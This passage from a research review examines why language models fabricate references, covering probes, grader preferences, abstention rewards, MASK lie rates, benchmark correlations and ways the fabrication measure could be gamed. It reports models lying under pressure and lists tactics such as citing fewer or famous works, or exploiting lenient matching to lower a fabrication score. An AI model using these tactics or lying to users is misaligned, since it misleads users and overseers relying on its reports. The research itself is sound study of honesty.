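Naboulsi also trained probes on the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones had an AUC of 0.947 on that task, but did no better than chance on references (0.434). A probe trained directly on references reached 0.886 on held-out questions. A probe for question difficulty scored only 0.522 at separating fabricated references from real ones, so the reference probe doesn't seem to be merely detecting difficulty.

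This result agrees with the earlier probe studies and has the same limits. Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model knows a reference is fake. The experiment also provides little evidence about training, because it covered only the finished model. An equally strong signal in a base model would suggest that post-training had changed how the model uses the information rather than whether the information is there.

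### How reliable are the labels?

Naboulsi searched five databases for each reference. A language model with web search then classified the 31,980 references that the databases hadn't confirmed. On 150 references that Naboulsi labelled by hand, this process was right about 72% of the time after weighting, compared with 55% for calling every reference real. About a fifth of its "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. No second person labelled any references, so we don't know how often another careful reader would disagree with Naboulsi's labels.

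The judge also became harsher during the study. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 references fabricated, 49.1% of the next 7,500, and 49.8% of the rest, although the mix of questions hardly changed. It assessed 12.9% of the middle 7,500 without searching, up from 1.6% of the first group. It later went back to searching almost every time, but the share it labeled fabricated didn't fall back to its earlier level.

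This would distort the comparisons only if it affected some models or prompts more than others. Naboulsi found no sign that it differed between training stages. One test showed a difference between prompts, mainly for the prompt that permitted uncertainty, but another showed none. Naboulsi also had the judge re-examine 500 references, and about one in six verdicts changed. That rate did not clearly differ between prompts, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

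The databases also confirmed some fabricated references. Naboulsi checked 20 confirmed references by hand and found that eight were fabricated. The judge therefore re-examined the 6,852 confirmed references that could affect the results, and classified 27% of them as fabricated. The figures above include this correction. Without it, the interaction for the original versions is 33.5 points instead of 47.8, and the gap between the prompts for citations and for length is 12.6 points instead of 28.4. The direction of these results is much more certain than their size.

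The study also covers only open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. It gives no evidence about how post-training affects the largest commercial models.

### Do graders reward citations?

Naboulsi trained a simple preference model to see whether a careless grader would favour models that fabricate. The preference model used four features of an answer: the number of references, whether they were in a standard format, and whether their authors and venues looked plausible. It scored the answer from OLMo 2's final version above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. This fell to 51.6%, almost an even split, when both answers had the same number of references, so the preference was for more references rather than more convincing ones.

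This result shows that a grader can favor answers with more references, but not that developers used such a grader. The preference model seems to have learned from Tülu 3 answers in which the post-trained version counted as the better one. Post-trained models cite much more in both families, so the preference model would naturally learn to prefer answers with more references.

In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers by models with web search. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *OmniScientist* (2025) likewise found that answers with more citations consistently scored higher in votes on literature reviews.

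Researchers seem less easily swayed by extra citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

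Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. All four preferred a wider range of sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. None significantly preferred a larger number of citations, and one, a model trained as a judge, strongly preferred fewer. Preference training therefore may not always reward a longer list of references.

Search Arena and SciArena tested systems that cite retrieved documents. For models working from memory, it would be more useful to compare an answer that contains an invented reference with one that states it has none.

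### Reward or obedience?

Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven". The main alternative explanation is that models fabricate references because post-training teaches them to follow instructions. If a user asks for two citations and the model remembers none, a model that has learned to comply will make them up, even if no grader ever rewarded a fabricated reference.

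Much of the evidence fits the idea that models fabricate references to comply with the user's request. Fabrication fell sharply when the prompt allowed uncertainty, and the models Naser tested gave no references when told not to. Compliance may also explain why most of the rise came with imitation training, which usually includes many examples of doing what the user asks.

It is less clear whether obedience explains all of the fabrication. The post-trained models fabricated references in about a third of their answers when given only the question, but many of these questions asked for a particular work and so already invited a reference. Preference training also raised fabrication after the models had learned to follow instructions. It may have rewarded citing, or just trained the models further to comply.

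The explanations also overlap, because developers reward models for following instructions. The important difference is whether training scored an invented reference higher than an honest statement that the model had none. If it did, a high fabrication rate partly reflects what developers rewarded, and better memory for papers would only partly fix it.

### Training models to abstain

Experiments on ordinary factual questions show how much the reward can matter. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with two scoring rules. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, but one gave −1 for an abstention and the other gave 0. For each question, their method samples several answers and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows average results on four sets of questions, without retrieval.

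| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abstention scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abstention scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

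The second rule works because it scores an abstention higher than an error. Suppose the model's sampled responses to a question are all either wrong answers or abstentions. The first rule scores them all −1, so the model learns nothing from them, while the second makes abstaining more likely. If one of the sampled answers is correct, it scores higher than the abstentions, and abstaining becomes less likely.

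Llama's guess rate was 78% before this training. It rose to 100% under the first rule and fell to 30% under the second. Compared with the first rule, the second removed about six correct answers and 43 wrong ones per 100 questions. Llama's abstentions were therefore far more selective than GPT-4o's in Kumaran and colleagues' test, which removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

Imitation alone had a similar effect to the first rule. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama to copy correct answers, it stopped abstaining and got 75.2% of questions wrong. This resembles the jump in fabrication after imitation training in Naboulsi's study, although Wei and colleagues didn't test references.

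Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can do this early in training. Once every sampled answer to a question is an abstention, the answers all get the same score and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the error penalties that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends.

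The effect of training depends on the size of the reward for abstaining and the choice of questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce errors with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to refuse unanswerable questions, and that adding unanswerable maths problems to the training helped prevent this.

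Some developers reward checked citations directly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a system that writes and answers peer reviews. An attempt loses a full point if any of its references is missing from the search records. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards a research agent for the share of its citations that lead to text it retrieved. These rewards teach models to cite what they have found, so they don't show whether a model working from memory can learn to admit that it has no reference.

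### An experiment on the reward

To determine the cause, researchers would have to do for references what Wei and colleagues did for factual questions. They could take a model that has finished imitation training and train three copies of it on the same prompts for the same number of steps. Every copy would get the same reward for following instructions. The first would also get a reward for each reference, real or not. The second would get that reward only for references that a database confirms, and would lose points for fabricated ones. The third would get no reward for references.

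If unchecked rewards cause fabrication, the first copy should invent more references than the third, even when the prompt doesn't ask for any. If models fabricate only to obey the prompt, those two copies should fabricate about equally often, and mainly when the prompt asks for references. Researchers should also count the real references each copy gives, since the second could lower its fabrication rate just by citing less.

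A second experiment should vary the imitation stage, where most of the rise occurred. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on the usual example answers, another on the same answers with the references removed, and a third on a set in which the writers sometimes admit they can't recall a reliable reference. All three would learn to follow instructions. If the first fabricated far more references than the other two, the usual examples would be a major cause.

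These experiments could show that a certain kind of training causes fabrication, but not that it is why existing models fabricate references. To show that, researchers would need to examine the data that developers used. The training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are public, so anyone could check how many references in the example answers are fabricated, and how often the preferred answer in a pair contains a fabricated reference when the rejected one doesn't.

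## Does honesty about references predict honesty about claims nobody can check?

Researchers count fabricated references because they can look references up. Many of the claims for which honesty matters most can't be checked this way. For example, a user can't see whether a model's stated reasons for recommending a treatment influenced the recommendation. Other examples are a claim to be 90% sure of an answer, a report that every test was run before a program was handed over, a forecast of next year's inflation, and a description of a meeting that nobody recorded.

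These claims are hard to check for different reasons. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. A log might show whether the model ran the tests, but someone would need time to read it. A claim about an unrecorded meeting may never be checkable. A model's account of its own reasons is especially hard to check, because even its written chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer.

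If models that fabricate fewer references are also more honest about claims nobody can check, people could use the fabrication rate to choose between models. But training a model to fabricate fewer references might not make it more honest elsewhere, just as a drug can lower a fever without curing the infection that caused it.

### How MASK detects lies

*The MASK Benchmark* compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and yes-or-no facts get two more related questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts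 it.

The researchers use the true answer only to measure accuracy, not to count lies, so the method could in principle work on claims that nobody can check. One of the benchmark's six kinds of prompt comes close to this. It gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. Only the researchers, who wrote the facts, can tell whether the model lied.

The paper reports that no kind of prompt produced a disproportionate share of the lies, so models don't seem to have lied much more about private facts than about well-documented ones. This is only suggestive, because the result is an average over all models and the prompts also differ in other ways.

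Lie rates ranged from 13.1% for Llama 3.2 1B to 63.0% for Grok 2, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 26.6%. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any run contained one, Claude's rate rose to 42.1%. The automatic labels are reasonably good, matching human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time.

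MASK excludes most fabricated references by design. It tests whether a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently, and a model that invents a paper usually has no belief about that paper. MASK therefore measures how a model behaves when it knows the answer, while the fabrication rate mostly reflects how it behaves when it doesn't. A model could invent references freely without ever contradicting anything it knew.

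Only three models clearly appear in both the MASK paper and the set of 26 that Topaz and colleagues tested. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of MASK examples and fabricated 35.9% of its biomedical references; GPT-4o mini lied in 45.3% and fabricated 83.4%; DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9% and fabricated 33.6%. The lie rates are almost equal even though the fabrication rates differ by up to about 50 points, but three models are too few to estimate a correlation. Scale Labs also notes that people wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against certain models, including GPT-4o mini, which may have raised those models' lie rates.

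Larger models usually fabricate fewer references, but they tend to lie more on the MASK benchmark. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score and 0.87 with accuracy. In the Qwen2.5 family, the lie rate rose from 15.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 49.2% at 72 billion.

Part of this trend arises because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. When the researchers removed those cases, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. In the Qwen figures, the share of lies still rises from 49% to 68% if we count only the examples in which the model clearly lied or clearly told the truth. A developer who moved to a larger model could therefore see fewer fabricated references but more lies under pressure.

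### How AA-Omniscience counts guesses

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to a reference test. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. For example, one is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models have no search tool and are told in the prompt that if they don't know an answer, it is better to say so than to get it wrong.

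A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. What the benchmark calls the hallucination rate is:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Apart from the partial answers, this score is the guess rate applied to ordinary facts, so it is the natural one to compare with reference fabrication. However, like reference fabrication, it covers only claims that somebody can check.

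More accurate models don't reliably have lower hallucination rates. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 26%. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some newer models have much lower rates. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update that dropped questions that had become too easy, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

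A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it must be declining nearly every question. That avoids false claims, but it doesn't show that the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

### Do the scores agree?

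The table compares biomedical fabrication rates from Topaz and colleagues with AA-Omniscience results that Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026. It covers 17 models that both tests included, but leaves out GPT-4o because the tests seem to have used different versions of it.

| Model | References fabricated | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
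| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 51% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 76% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 25% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.6% | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 61% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1% | 80% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 87% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | 87% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.5% | 78% | 17% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 56.4% | 81% | 20% |
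| Qwen3-235B | 76.1% | 71% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 93% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.6% | 91% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 78% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.0% | 82% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.2% | 94% | 16% |

We calculated the rank correlations below from the unrounded figures. The last column shows how strongly fabrication correlates with lack of knowledge, measured by the share of AA-Omniscience questions that a model did not answer correctly.

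| Models included | Correlation with hallucination rate | Correlation with lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Without Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Without the four Claude models | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Across 17 models, those that fabricated fewer references also tended to guess less on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.55. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The models also aren't independent, since several come from the same developers.

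The correlation also depends heavily on the Claude models. Among the other 13 models it falls to 0.29, which could easily be chance, while the correlation with lack of knowledge stays at 0.74. In most of these models, the fabrication rate seems to reflect knowledge more than willingness to guess. Dropping models after seeing the results is risky, but there is an independent reason to treat Haiku 4.5 separately, because it was the only one of the 17 that declined a substantial share of the biomedical requests.

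The wording of the prompts may hide some real agreement. The biomedical prompt asked for a complete reference, and 15 of the 17 models had guess rates of about 98% or more, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The same 15 had rates from 61% to 94% on AA-Omniscience, which invites models to admit ignorance.

The two exceptions, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, also had the two lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. If the two measures were unrelated, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This is some evidence that the same tendency to admit ignorance affects both measures, but both models come from Anthropic, so the result may reflect one developer's training rather than a general pattern across models.

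Hallucination rates also depend on whether the model uses extended reasoning. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 93% to 71%, while Qwen3-235B's rose from 71% to 89%. The calculation uses versions without extended reasoning where both are available. Using the reasoning versions instead gives a similar correlation across all 17 models, between 0.52 and 0.57.

Imperfect scoring could also make a real relationship look weaker than it is. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination on outputs from older models. Most of the measures correlated weakly with each other, and only a GPT-4 judge agreed consistently with people. If measures correlate weakly even on the same text, we shouldn't expect very high correlations between different tests.

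### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the effect of the prompt

Naser's results show the opposite pattern. Eight of the ten models in that study also appear in the AA-Omniscience list, and those that fabricated more references tended to guess less on AA-Omniscience. By this report's calculation, the correlation between fabrication and hallucination rate is −0.33 at Naser's strict cutoff and −0.50 at the looser one. Eight models is a very small sample. The results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano may also mostly reflect copying from supplied lists, but excluding those two makes the correlation more negative.

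Haiku 4.5 is the clearest example. It came last in Naser's study at the strict cutoff and second to last at the looser one. Yet it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model Jackson and colleagues tested when they launched AA-Omniscience, and the fifth-lowest fabrication rate of 26 in the biomedical test. The MASK paper has no score for Haiku 4.5 because the model came out later.

The prompts probably explain most of this. Naser asked for at least eight papers, which discouraged models from abstaining. The AA-Omniscience prompt invited models to admit ignorance, and Haiku 4.5 often did.

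On AA-Omniscience, Haiku 4.5 got 14% of the questions right and 21% wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39% right and 53% wrong. If both had been required to answer every question, Haiku 4.5 would probably have given more false answers than Gemini because its knowledge is more limited. A test that discourages abstention therefore penalises models like Haiku 4.5, which do well when they can decline to answer.

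Haiku 4.5 admits ignorance when the prompt makes this acceptable, and much less often when the prompt demands a list. Its results therefore don't show that it is honest in one domain and dishonest in another. To compare honesty about references with honesty about other facts, researchers would need to use the same wording and the same permission to abstain in both tests.

### Guessing and cheating

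Honesty can also vary between kinds of behaviour. A model could rarely cheat on tasks and still often guess when asked about facts. Cheating means breaking a task's rules to get a better result, while a wrong factual answer may come from misplaced confidence. A developer can also work on one problem and not the other. Even a model that rarely cheats might misreport its work, because it could follow every rule and still say that it tested something it hadn't.

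No single honesty score, including the reference fabrication rate, is likely to predict all the others. The fabrication rate might help predict how readily a model states unrecorded facts, because in both cases the model has to fill a gap in its information. It is less likely to predict how a model describes its own actions, since the model usually has that information available.

### Honesty tests in developers' safety reports

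Developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, with their models. If these included both honesty scores and fabrication rates, outsiders could compare many more models. The examples below use other measures.

OpenAI's chart for the GPT-5 models shows hallucination rates without web browsing on LongFact and FActScore, which break long answers into separate factual claims and check them. Across seven models and three sets of questions, the rates run from 0.8% to 37.7%. A low rate means few claims are false, which could come from knowledge, caution or both. The chart gives no separate figure for references.

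OpenAI's earlier report on o1 looked for made-up sources only as part of a wider test for deception, so it gives no fabrication rate either. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 had a section on honesty, but as *The MASK Benchmark* points out, it defined honesty as "providing accurate and factual information", which is a definition of accuracy.

With little extra work, developers could make these reports more informative by publishing three rates for the same model and settings: how often it invents a reference when none exists, how often it guesses on ordinary questions, and how often it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Readers could then see whether the rates rise and fall together from one version to the next.

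### Would training against fabrication carry over?

Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that lowering a model's fabrication rate makes it more honest elsewhere. Some developers may take more care over every kind of honesty, so their models do well on all the tests. A developer who trained a model only to avoid fabricating references might improve only that score.

Honesty about references may carry over to claims nobody can check, because inventing a reference and inventing an unrecorded fact may come from the same disposition. In both cases, the model has little information and produces specific details anyway. If training taught it to notice this and say so, it could do the same for questions about a private conversation as for questions about a paper. The training examples could then be references, which are easy to check, and the benefit would extend to claims that are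 not.

MASK provides some indirect evidence that honesty can be a fairly general trait. It estimated how much each model values honesty from its choices between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more also lied less under pressure. The correlation was −0.52 when cases without a consistent belief were included, and stronger when they were excluded. But this compares finished models, and nobody had changed one trait to see what happened to the other.

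The main reason for doubt is that training on references can reward a narrow rule about citations as much as general honesty. Suppose one model becomes careful about everything it doesn't know, and another becomes careful only when it writes a citation. If the grader checks only citations, both get the same reward. The model with the narrow rule might even get more reward overall if other parts of the training favor confident answers that nobody checks.

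The model could also learn to make its unfounded claims without references, as the systems in Davis and Mahmoud's test tended to do when citation requirements were looser. A penalty on fabricated references alone would not penalize those claims, and might encourage them.

Research on models' internal signals is not very reassuring either. In Naboulsi's study, a probe that separated true statements from false ones did no better than chance on references. If a model uses different signals to recognise an invented paper and a false statement, training it to act on one may not make it act on the other. However, Obeso and colleagues trained probes that flagged invented names, dates and citations together, so the signal for invented citations may overlap more with the signal for other made-up details than with the signal for false statements in general.

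Experiments on other kinds of misbehaviour suggest that training material matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a task quite different from the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

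Penalising a model for each fabricated reference looks much like training on cases similar to the test, so by analogy it might lead the model to fabricate fewer references but change little else. Training that covers many kinds of ignorance and explains why admitting it matters might generalise better. The analogy is loose because the study measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, where the model usually had the relevant facts. Admitting that you can't remember a paper may depend on different things from refusing to act badly.

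Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model. They could train the first to avoid fabricating references and the second to admit ignorance on a broad mixture of questions that contains no references. The third would get the same amount of ordinary training, with no reward for either behavior. If the first copy then made fewer unfounded claims than the third about private facts, its own actions and future events, honesty about references would have carried over to claims nobody can check. The second copy would show whether broad training works better and whether it also reduces fabricated references.

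The researchers would also have to count each copy's correct answers, so that mere reluctance to answer didn't pass for honesty.

### Claims that become checkable later

Any such experiment needs a way to score claims that nobody can check. One solution is to use claims that nobody can check yet but that researchers can check later, such as claims about the results of finished clinical trials that haven't been published yet, the contents of court records that a judge has ordered unsealed on a fixed date, or events a few months away.

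Researchers could, for example, ask a model without search what an unpublished trial found. An honest answer could be "I don't know" or an estimate labelled as one. If the model instead states as fact that the drug reduced deaths by 23%, it has claimed knowledge it lacks. The researchers would save every answer with its date and wait for the trial to be published.

Researchers could see immediately that a model had claimed to know an unpublished trial's result. By checking the answer later, they could judge whether the result might have leaked into the model's training data. If a model gave precise, correct results for many unpublished trials, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the researchers could discard those questions rather than count the answers as dishonest. They could also measure how accurate the model's openly labelled estimates were.

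Half the questions should concern similar trials that were published before the model's training data ended. A model that declined every question would do badly on these. The researchers could also compare how often the model invents details about the published trials, which anyone can look up, with how often it does so about the unpublished ones. If it invents far more about the unpublished trials, it may be careful mainly where a check is possible, but it will also know less about those trials, which could also explain the difference. A fairer comparison would use only unpublished trials and vary whether the prompt includes a true statement that the researchers will check the answers later.

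Forecasts need a different score, because an honest forecaster can be wrong. Researchers could ask the model for probabilities and check whether events it rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time. If only 120 of 200 such events occur, the model is badly overconfident. That alone doesn't make it dishonest, since the probabilities it gives may match its actual estimates.

MASK's method could help separate these cases. Researchers could ask for each forecast neutrally, and then again in a setting where the user would welcome more confidence, such as a pitch to investors. If the model gives 60% when asked neutrally and 90% for the pitch, with no new information, it is overstating its confidence. Researchers can see the contradiction immediately, and the outcome later shows which figure was closer. This test would miss a model that exaggerates by the same amount in both settings.

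Claims about the model's own work are easier to test, because researchers can keep a full log. They could give an agent a long task that includes a few steps it can't complete, ask it to summarize what it did, and compare the summary with the log. Users seldom have time to make this comparison, so the test would cover claims that they can't check in practice.

A model's reasons are the hardest claims to check, since no later event reveals them. Researchers can sometimes test an explanation by changing the factor the model says was decisive and seeing whether its answer changes. Suppose a model says it rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. If it still rejects the applicant after researchers add ten years of experience, its explanation was at best incomplete. But the model may not know what influenced it, so a false explanation may be an honest mistake.

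With these scores, researchers could repeat the comparison between models properly. If the true correlation with reference fabrication were 0.5, they would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few developers have that many distinct models, and versions from the same company aren't fully independent. An experiment that trained copies of one model to handle references more honestly would need far fewer models, and would show whether better conduct with references causes better conduct elsewhere.

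## How could the measure be gamed, and what would prevent it?

A measure may stop being informative once someone has a strong reason to improve it. Suppose that, among models never trained on references, those that readily admit ignorance also have lower fabrication rates. A low rate is then some evidence of honesty. But if a developer starts to reward a low rate, training will strengthen any behaviour that lowers it, including some that are easier to learn than honesty. The rate then becomes weaker evidence of honesty, even if nobody meant to cheat.

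*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a gap between looking sourced and being sourced. Training against fabrication could close that gap, but a model that cites only sources that exist could still be dishonest about what it knows.

### Ways to lower the rate

The simplest way to game the measure is for a model to refuse more requests. This helps users only if the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise invent a reference.

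A model can also improve its score by giving fewer references per answer. If each reference has a 10% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, 57% of answers with eight references will contain at least one fabrication, compared with 10% of answers with one. A study that counts affected answers would report a large improvement, although no reference had become more reliable. Counting individual references avoids this problem, because giving fewer references then lowers the rate only if the model drops the doubtful ones, which is what users would want.

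A model could also lower its fabrication rate by citing only famous works. The ten best-known papers in a field may be enough for a student writing a first essay, but a specialist already knows them and may need something narrower.

Naser's results include a pattern that gaming would also produce. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest fabrication rate, gave only 3,555 citations, while most of the other models gave between 6,800 and 9,000. The median real work it cited had itself been cited 1,036 times. A model trained to cite little and stick to famous works would show this pattern, but so would one that mostly copied from supplied lists, as GPT-5-mini probably did, so the figures are not evidence that OpenAI gamed the measure. GPT-5-nano cited even fewer works, and its median work was cited slightly more often, yet its measured fabrication rate was about twice as high.

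A model could lower its fabrication rate by citing real but irrelevant works, but this would leave users worse off. Readers who look up a citation soon discover if the paper is invented, but if it exists, they may trust the claim without reading further.

A model could also learn what the matching program accepts. Under Naser's scoring rule, for example, a reference with the right authors and year passes if its title shares two-thirds of its distinct words with the real title. A reference with an inexact title helps users only if it still leads them to the intended paper.

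Finally, a developer can leave the model unchanged and add a program that deletes any reference it can't find in a database. Suppose a model gives 80 real references and 20 invented ones, and the program deletes all the invented ones and 5% of the real ones. Users now see 76 real references, and the fabrication rate has fallen from 20% to zero. This helps users, but the model still invents references as often as before. The sentences that cited the deleted references also stay in the answer, with nothing to show that their sources were made up. Replacing each deleted reference with a note that no source was found would be more honest and almost as easy.

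### What happened when citations earned points

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained Qwen3-8B with a bad reward to see what it would learn. The training used yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. An answer earned points for its number of citations (weight 1.0), its legal vocabulary (0.7) and its length (0.3), each compared with the model's original answers, but none for being correct. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows the results on 320 questions not used in training.

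| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers with a clear "yes" or "no" | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Length had the smallest weight but changed the most relative to its usual variation, presumably because writing more is easy.

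Accuracy collapsed because the model stopped giving answers, at least partly because of a length limit. The program cut off every response at 256 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), and the prompt required the answer to come at the end. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than fit in 256 tokens. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many were probably cut off before the answer.

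Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help, but they haven't done so. Their proof that never answering is the best response to such a reward assumes that committed answers tend to be shorter. A long response ending with "Answer: Yes" would score just as well if it fitted within the limit.

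It is also unclear whether the model could still reason as well as before. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right.

Sahoo and Shenk's program extracted 12 case names, eight of them different, from the trained model's answers to those 84 questions. All 12 passed a format check, which required only that each party's name have at least three characters. One name, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Another, "Shoe v. Washington", is probably the real *International Shoe v. Washington*, which the program had cut short. Nobody looked the names up in a case database, so the experiment doesn't give a fabrication rate, but it does show that a reward or test based on format would have accepted all 12.

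The experiment also included a score meant to detect this kind of gaming. It measured how lawyerly an answer looked, using the same three features as the reward, and depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that a case-law database confirms. That would remove the incentive to invent cases, but a model could still earn points by citing real cases that have nothing to do with the question.

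### Rewards that use real lookups

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by rewarding one particular source. They gave Qwen3-4B a passage from a published paper with a citation removed, and the model searched Semantic Scholar for the missing paper. It earned one point for choosing the paper the original author had cited and nothing otherwise. After training on 350 passages, its accuracy on 299 new ones rose from 49.4% to 59.8%, averaged over three runs. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%, and the model also became slightly better at picking it out.

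This reward is hard to game because the model gets it only for choosing the paper that the passage's author cited. Refusing gets no reward, and neither does choosing a famous or irrelevant paper that the author didn't cite. But a different paper that supports the passage equally well also gets no reward. And because a wrong choice is scored the same as no choice, the reward doesn't encourage the model to report that it hasn't found the source.

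The fabrication rate would not have shown this improvement, because the model could select only papers that its search had returned and so couldn't invent one before or after training.

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, an attempt at a peer review loses a full point if it contains any ungrounded reference, meaning one that is missing from the model's search records. The average score on this rule rose from −0.817 to 0.856 during training. If a review with no ungrounded references scores +1, which the paper implies but doesn't state, the share of reviews with at least one fell from about 91% to 7%. An ungrounded reference isn't necessarily invented, because a real paper that the model remembered but hadn't retrieved would also count.

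The result is impressive, but the test applied the same rule as the reward, so it can't show whether the model had become more careful in other ways. The reward also favoured short reference lists, typically of two to five works, which left fewer chances for error. The researchers report still occasionally seeing fabricated citations or misattributed claims.

Human judges would not have been a good substitute for the lookup. They preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to human-written ones in 90% of comparisons, even though GPT-5.2 scored −0.463 on the rule about references. They preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones slightly less often.

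### Testing a reward before using it

Developers can look for loopholes in a reward before they train a model with it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, took saved answers from a model that searches for evidence and replaced one cited passage with another real passage that the model had never retrieved, leaving everything else unchanged. They counted the swap as a success if the reward scored the altered answer at least as high as the original.

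The original reward combined answer quality, evidence, a deduction for searching and several other penalties. Across 593 questions, answers with a nonexistent citation never scored higher. But replacing a citation with one to a real passage that the model hadn't retrieved raised the score 4.3% of the time when the researchers used the first replacement their program suggested, and 6.7% when they used the highest-scoring of up to eight. Checking only that the cited passages exist would not have caught these replacements.

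The original reward had a small penalty for citing unretrieved passages. When Liu and colleagues added a much larger one, no swap succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.5%. With a broader set of penalties, 3.4% of the highest-scoring swaps still succeeded. One of the extra penalties applied to passages that the benchmark's annotators hadn't marked as evidence. Swapping out such a passage removed that penalty, which could outweigh the added penalty for citing an unretrieved passage.

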